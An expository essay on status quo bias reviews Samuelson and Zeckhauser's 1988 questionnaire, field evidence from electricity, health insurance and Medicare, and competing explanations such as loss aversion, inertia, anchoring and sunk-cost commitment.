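The Harvard employees had chosen their own plans, so the effect of the status quo was hard to separate from their tastes. In *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) studied the reliability of electricity, which households do not usually choose. They surveyed two groups of Californians, one with much more reliable service than the other. Everyone ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including their current one, and knew that the answers would help shape company policy.

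Kahneman and colleagues report that 60.2 percent of the households with reliable service ranked their own service first. Only 5.7 percent preferred the other group's service, which came with a 30 percent discount. Of the households with unreliable service, 58.3 percent ranked their own first, and 5.8 percent preferred the reliable service at a 30 percent higher price. The two groups had similar incomes and electricity use.

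If the two groups had similar tastes, at least one of them was leaning toward what it already had. But households with frequent outages may have learned to live with them, by buying candles or keeping less in the freezer, so better service really would be worth less to them. Kahneman and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out. The survey also recorded what people said they wanted rather than what they would have paid for, and it had no neutral group.

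Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, came much closer to the test that the Harvard data required. He followed the health plan choices of employees at a large American firm over six years. Midway through that period, the firm replaced most of its plans and made everyone choose again. In the following years, anyone who did nothing kept the same plan, while plan prices changed substantially.

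Handel's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) describes a comparison between two groups of about 1,500 employees who joined the firm a year apart. Between their arrivals, the price of the most comprehensive coverage rose by $2,000 a year relative to the alternatives. Employees who arrived after the increase were much less likely to choose that coverage than the earlier arrivals were to have it. The two groups were almost identical demographically, and the earlier arrivals had had one year to grow attached to a doctor, whereas Harvard's old enrollees had mostly had seven or more.

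Handel used a statistical model that also allowed for health and attitudes to risk, and estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. His term "inertia" is broader than status quo bias because it includes the real cost of switching as well as the failure to reconsider, and the comparison cannot separate the two. It also cannot separate a pull toward the previous plan from a pull toward the default, because the previous plan was the default after the forced choice.

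Handel also found that less inertia could leave people worse off as a group. When healthy employees stay in a comprehensive plan that no longer suits them, they help pay for the sick and keep the plan's price down. In his simulation, when inertia was cut by three-quarters, so many of them left that the price rose and few people remained in the plan. The overall loss equaled about 8 percent of premiums.

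In the American Medicare program for older people, the default sometimes differs from a member's previous plan. Members can leave traditional Medicare, which the government runs, for a private Medicare Advantage plan. If the insurer withdraws that plan, the member has about four months to choose another, and anyone who does nothing goes back to traditional Medicare. In a chapter of *Nudging Health* (2016), edited by Cohen, Lynch and Robertson, Sinaiko and Zeckhauser describe the choices of nearly 233,000 people whose plans ended this way between 2006 and 2010.

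Most people who lost a private plan went against the default and chose another one. In 2006, 95 percent of those who lost an HMO plan did so, while only 16 percent of 65-year-olds joining Medicare that year chose a private plan. In 2009, 83 percent of those who lost an HMO or a private fee-for-service plan chose another private plan. Since nobody could keep the old plan, simple inertia cannot account for these choices. People may still have preferred private plans, or, like the German townspeople who rebuilt their old streets, they may have wanted a close copy of what they had lost. Sinaiko and Zeckhauser think both played a part, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

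If lasting preferences are the main reason, some of the persistence at Harvard may have been equally reasonable. Existing members can still choose very differently from newcomers even when they have to choose again.

Some people still lost drug coverage by default. All these plans had included it, but people in traditional Medicare have to sign up for it separately. Among people who ended up in traditional Medicare, 21 percent lost their drug coverage, compared with 2 percent of those who chose another private plan. The government subsidizes the coverage heavily, so few of them are likely to have dropped it on purpose.

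Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2015) tried to measure separate sources of inertia in the Texas electricity market, where households can choose their power company. They distinguished households that did not look for another company from households that looked and still favored their old one. Households rarely looked, and when they did, they favored the established company because of its brand. The estimate does not separate households that forgot about the choice from those that found searching too much trouble. Favoring the old company after comparing it with others is closer to what the 1988 questionnaire measured, since the students saw all the options, but a household may also have good reasons to trust a company it knows.

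## Why people stay: the authors' explanations and the replies

Samuelson and Zeckhauser sorted the explanations into three groups. People may stay for rational reasons, because switching takes money or effort or because its outcome is uncertain. They may misjudge their options through loss aversion or anchoring. Or they may feel committed to the status quo, for instance because they have already spent money on it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought all three groups matter in daily life, but that rational reasons could not explain the answers to their questionnaire.

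### Rational reasons

Transition costs are the most obvious rational reason to stay with the status quo. The United States still uses inches and pounds because switching would be expensive, although Samuelson and Zeckhauser considered the metric system clearly better.

Uncertainty can justify staying even when switching is free. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cited a 1982 model by the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which a shopper chooses between two brands that look identical, either of which may work well or fail. The shopper picks one at random. If it works, the other can be no better, so there is no reason to try it. When failures are rare, most shoppers stay with the brand they tried first. Two people with the same tastes can therefore buy different brands for years without either making a mistake, even though their behavior looks like status quo bias.

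The argument weakens when an untried option might be better than the current one, because occasional experiments are then worthwhile. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich every working day for 26 years, switched to chicken salad in 1968, and had eaten it ever since. They thought he should have tried something else at least now and then.

Comparing options also takes effort, so a person may sensibly do it once, keep the chosen option until something important changes, and trust the choice even after forgetting the reasons for it.

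Samuelson and Zeckhauser argued that differences in information and switching costs mattered little in their questionnaire, because the questions gave as much information about the alternatives as about the status quo and switching cost nothing. They reworded only the inheritance, mattress, car and airline questions to stress the lack of cost, and this made no significant difference. They did not reword the job question, which produced some of the largest effects, even though changing jobs in it usually meant moving across the country. Their list of questions in which a change costs nothing also omits it.

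Xiao and colleagues point out that participants could have imagined the expense and effort of moving and building a new personal network. Participants could also have assumed that they knew more about their current college than about the others, though Xiao and colleagues doubt that many thought this hard about an imaginary job. They also suggest that some participants may have kept the portfolio in the inheritance question to avoid working out the expected returns.

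Samuelson and Zeckhauser conceded that in the budget and prison questions, a student could reason that someone must have chosen the status quo for good reason. The budget question gives almost no information about which split would save more lives, so the commission's current split is the best clue available, and students who got the neutral version did not have it. Rational students could therefore choose a 70–30 split more often when it was the status quo. The budget question gave the strongest results in the 2021 replication, so this concession affects some of the best evidence for the bias.

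### Loss aversion

Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured the bias in rent in Question 8, which asked students to imagine running a small consulting firm whose lease was about to end. An older building was nearer to a group of clients, while a newer one had more space and was nearer to the airport and the student's home. Fifty-eight students started in the older building and stated how much extra rent they would pay to move to the newer one. Another 75 started in the newer building and stated how large a rent cut they would need to move to the older one. In most copies of the question, the new landlord paid the moving costs.

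Comparing the two answers requires a common base, because going from $100 to $125 is a 25 percent increase, but going from $125 to $100 is a 20 percent cut. As a share of the new building's rent, students offered an average of 10.1 percent to move in and demanded 22.4 percent to move out. Samuelson and Zeckhauser took the midpoint, about 16 percent, as the true value of the better office. On that assumption, the status quo shifted the answers by about 6 percentage points in either direction, or 38 percent of that value.

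Loss aversion would produce this gap, since students who leave the new building lose its advantages, but so would a dislike of moving. Suppose a student thinks the new building is worth 16 percent more rent and would pay 6 percent to avoid the disruption of a move. That student would offer 10 percent to move in and demand 22 percent to move out. Six percent of a year's rent is about three weeks' rent, a plausible amount to pay to avoid losing working days and confusing clients. Students may also have answered as if they were haggling, offering less than they would pay and demanding more than they would accept.

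Experiments with real goods deal with both objections. Kahneman and colleagues first had Cornell students trade tokens with a fixed cash value. The number of trades matched the theoretical prediction almost exactly, so neither haggling habits nor the trouble of trading prevented trades. They then gave coffee mugs to every other student. Since chance had decided who got one, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In four rounds of trading, students sold 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs.

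In another experiment, 77 students at Simon Fraser University stated prices for a mug. Sellers, who already had one, wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while buyers would pay a median of $2.87. A third group, the "choosers", had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. They faced the same two outcomes as the sellers, but their median price was $3.12. As in a neutral version of a question, neither option was the choosers' status quo, so their answers suggest that most of the gap between sellers and buyers comes from reluctance to give up the mug.

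Samuelson and Zeckhauser accepted that loss aversion contributes to status quo bias but denied that it is the only cause. They had found the bias in the budget, car color and airline questions, which they said did not present anything as a gain or a loss. In 1991, Kahneman and colleagues nevertheless presented the bias as an implication of loss aversion. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (1991), Tversky and Kahneman built a formal theory of consumer choice on loss aversion, but accepted that status quo bias can have other causes.

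In this theory, people compare each alternative with what they have now, even if the question does not mention losses. A buyer who expects a red car and is offered a silver one may feel the loss of the red. The absence of words like "gain" and "loss" is therefore poor evidence against loss aversion. The budget question, as Xiao and colleagues worded it, does mention gains and losses, since every alternative to the status quo cuts one program and raises the other by the same amount.

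### Inertia as a rival explanation

Gal thinks loss aversion isn't needed to explain status quo bias. He argues that people do nothing unless they have a motive to act, and that their preferences are often too vague to provide one. Someone might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7. In that case an owner will keep the mug and a non-owner will keep the money, even if neither gives losses extra weight. He also objects that researchers explain status quo bias by loss aversion and then cite the bias as evidence for loss aversion.

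To test his idea, Gal asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or in Philadelphia. They could swap it for one from the other city with hardly any time or effort. Over 85 percent chose to keep their coin. Loss aversion cannot easily explain this, because a person who swaps one quarter for another loses nothing. The experiment shows that people keep what they have when they have no reason to switch, but it does not measure how much inertia matters when the options differ as much as two jobs do.

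The mug prices are harder for Gal to explain. Choosers had neither a mug nor money to keep, so if vague preferences fully explained the gap, their price should have been well above the buyers' price and well below the sellers'. It was $4 below the sellers' price but only 25 cents above the buyers'. Gal also discusses a 1994 study by Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes, who asked people for a range of prices to allow for vagueness. The whole buying range tended to lie well below the whole selling range. Gal replies that these ranges did not measure the kind of vagueness he means.

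Gal argues in *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy* that loss aversion is wrong and has survived contrary evidence. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* cites six experiments by Ert and Erev, who concluded in 2013 that people weigh losses more heavily than gains in some settings but not in others. Mrkva and others defended the idea in a 2020 paper with "reports of its death are greatly exaggerated" in its title. Loss aversion probably causes some status quo bias, but participants' answers in the 1988 study do not show how much.

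### Anchoring

Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought anchoring was the best explanation. Their clearest evidence is Question 7, in which the student is a water commissioner during a drought and must divide 450,000 acre-feet of reserve water between a town and local farmers. The town wants 260,000 and the farmers want over 350,000. In the last drought, the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version of the question.

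The students allocated more to the town when the previous allocation was higher. Their average rose from 153,000 to 183,000 and then to 200,000. (The percentages in the paper imply about 190,000 for the middle figure, but the order is the same.) Increasing the old allocation by 200,000 raised the new one by about 47,000, roughly a quarter as much.

Few students repeated an extreme allocation. Only 21 percent gave the town 100,000 when that was the previous figure, and only 6 percent gave it 300,000 when that was the previous figure, which was more than the town had asked for. Most moved part of the way toward the middle, as anchoring predicts.

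But the previous allocation may have been useful information. A commissioner who had managed a drought three years earlier presumably knew something about local needs, and a sensible successor would give that judgment some weight. The experiment could separate anchoring from this inference only if the students knew that the starting figure was arbitrary. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Ariely and others that used an arbitrary figure, people's social security numbers. People with higher numbers named higher prices for a bottle of wine. One later study replicated the finding, but two others challenged it.

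Anchoring is also harder to apply to the six main questions, because a student cannot adjust partway from a red car to a white one, as they could with a quantity of water. For such choices, Samuelson and Zeckhauser proposed that people study only some of the alternatives. A Harvard employee who understands their current health plan may compare it with only two of the other seven, so the current plan is always considered but most of the alternatives are not. This explanation is plausible for health insurance, but less so for a questionnaire that described at most three alternatives, in a line or two each. Limiting the comparison can also be a rational response to the time and effort that analysis takes, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser recognized when they called it a reasonable strategy.

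### Commitment to earlier choices

People often continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. Economists call such spending a sunk cost and teach that it should not affect a decision, since no choice can recover it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser borrowed an example from Thaler about a woman who has paid for a series of concerts. She feels she must attend every one, though she would have skipped some if the tickets had been free.

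They also described an experiment they had run several times in classes at Boston University. Half the class read the pros and cons of launching a new product, and over 90 percent decided to launch it. These students then learned that the first year had gone badly and that the cons now seemed to outweigh the pros. About 60 percent chose to keep investing. The other half received the same news but were told that another group of managers had made the original decision. Only about 35 percent of them chose to continue.

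Continuing was the status quo for everyone, so the gap suggests that people hold on more firmly to a status quo they chose themselves. The gap could also have arisen because the students who launched the product had read a strongly favorable case for it, which the others apparently had not, and some may have remained optimistic. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did not report how many students took part.

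The psychologist Ellen Langer found an even larger effect of personal choice. Each of 27 people held a football card, and one card would win $50, so a card was worth about $1.85. People who had picked their card wanted an average of $8.67 to give it up, while people who had been handed one wanted $1.96. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attributed the difference to a wish to feel in control. But the people who were handed a card asked for almost exactly what it was worth, so the experiment offers little support for a bias toward a status quo that someone else has imposed. In the six main questions, someone else had nearly always set the status quo.

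Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested that a drive for consistency could operate even then. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, students did a tedious task and then accepted money to tell another student that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On one interpretation, the students paid $1 inferred their opinion from what they had said, because $1 was too little to explain a lie. People might likewise infer that they like the status quo from having lived with it.

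Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought the bias in the car color question could arise because people infer their own tastes from their earlier choices. Xiao and colleagues used the same theory to explain why the bias largely failed to appear when they repeated the question. They argued that participants would not have taken the car's color as a sign of their own taste, because the dealer at first had only one suitable car. If the theory can explain both results, the car question does not test it.

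The regret explanation can be tested against the 1988 results. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected regret to matter in the inheritance, mattress and job questions, where people may later learn that another option would have been better. In the budget question, nobody would find out. Yet the bias was stronger in the budget question than in the inheritance question, so regret is unlikely to be the main cause.

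### What a cleaner experiment would need

The case against rational explanations is weaker than Samuelson and Zeckhauser believed. The car color question is the hardest to explain rationally, since the buyer can have any of the cars on the same terms, but it replicated poorly. The budget question replicated well but lets students infer that the status quo is a good choice. The airline question gave mixed results. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also used these three questions to argue that the bias can occur without loss aversion.

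A cleaner experiment would set the status quo by a coin toss in front of the participants, so that nobody could take it as advice. The options would be real, keeping and switching would take the same effort, and a neutral group would start with nothing. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment by Loewenstein and Kahneman that met some of these conditions. In a class of 63 students, half received a pen and the others a token for an unspecified gift. Everyone then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56 percent chose the pen, compared with 24 percent of the others.

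A student probably learned little about pens from being given one, and swapping it took little effort. The owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did, which Kahneman and colleagues took as a sign that giving up a pen is painful. An owner who did not care either way might also have kept the pen out of inertia.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary more than the status quo. They could measure commitment by letting some participants choose their starting option and assigning one to others. They could also offer some people a nearly identical item in exchange for their own, which inertia would lead them to refuse but loss aversion would not. Arbitrary starting amounts could test for anchoring. Each comparison would need far more participants than a typical version had in 1988.

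### The paper's influence

Samuelson and Zeckhauser applied their questionnaire results to market shares. They cited a 1986 study which found that the first brand to enter a market kept 58.5 percent of sales after one rival arrived, 43.6 percent after two and 35.7 percent after three. The equations from the questionnaire predict about 59, 45 and 38.5 percent if all the brands would otherwise be equally popular. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked whether the match was a coincidence. It may well be, because, as they acknowledged, first brands can have other advantages, such as a familiar name and more experience.

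By 2021, the paper had over 5,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to Xiao and colleagues. Some economists responded by building the bias into formal models. Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) proposed a theory that allows for the bias and includes standard rational choice theory as a special case. In their *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), people still maximize utility, but what they already have limits the options they consider. In *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018), people subtract a switching cost from the utility of each alternative. This resembles Samuelson and Zeckhauser's description of the bias as a cost that people perceive but do not bear.

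The idea also became part of research on defaults. Xiao and colleagues cite studies of organ donation, where a law that presumes consent unless people opt out may save thousands of lives. Kahneman and colleagues report that when the American Economic Association considered letting members drop one of its three journals for a credit, prominent economists predicted that fewer members would drop one if all three were the default.

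In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for status quo bias in ethics. They would ask someone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, for example, whether lowering it would also be bad. Someone who objects to both should explain why the present level is about right, and otherwise may be showing the bias. Jacob Nebel replied in 2015 that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational, because people may have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them.
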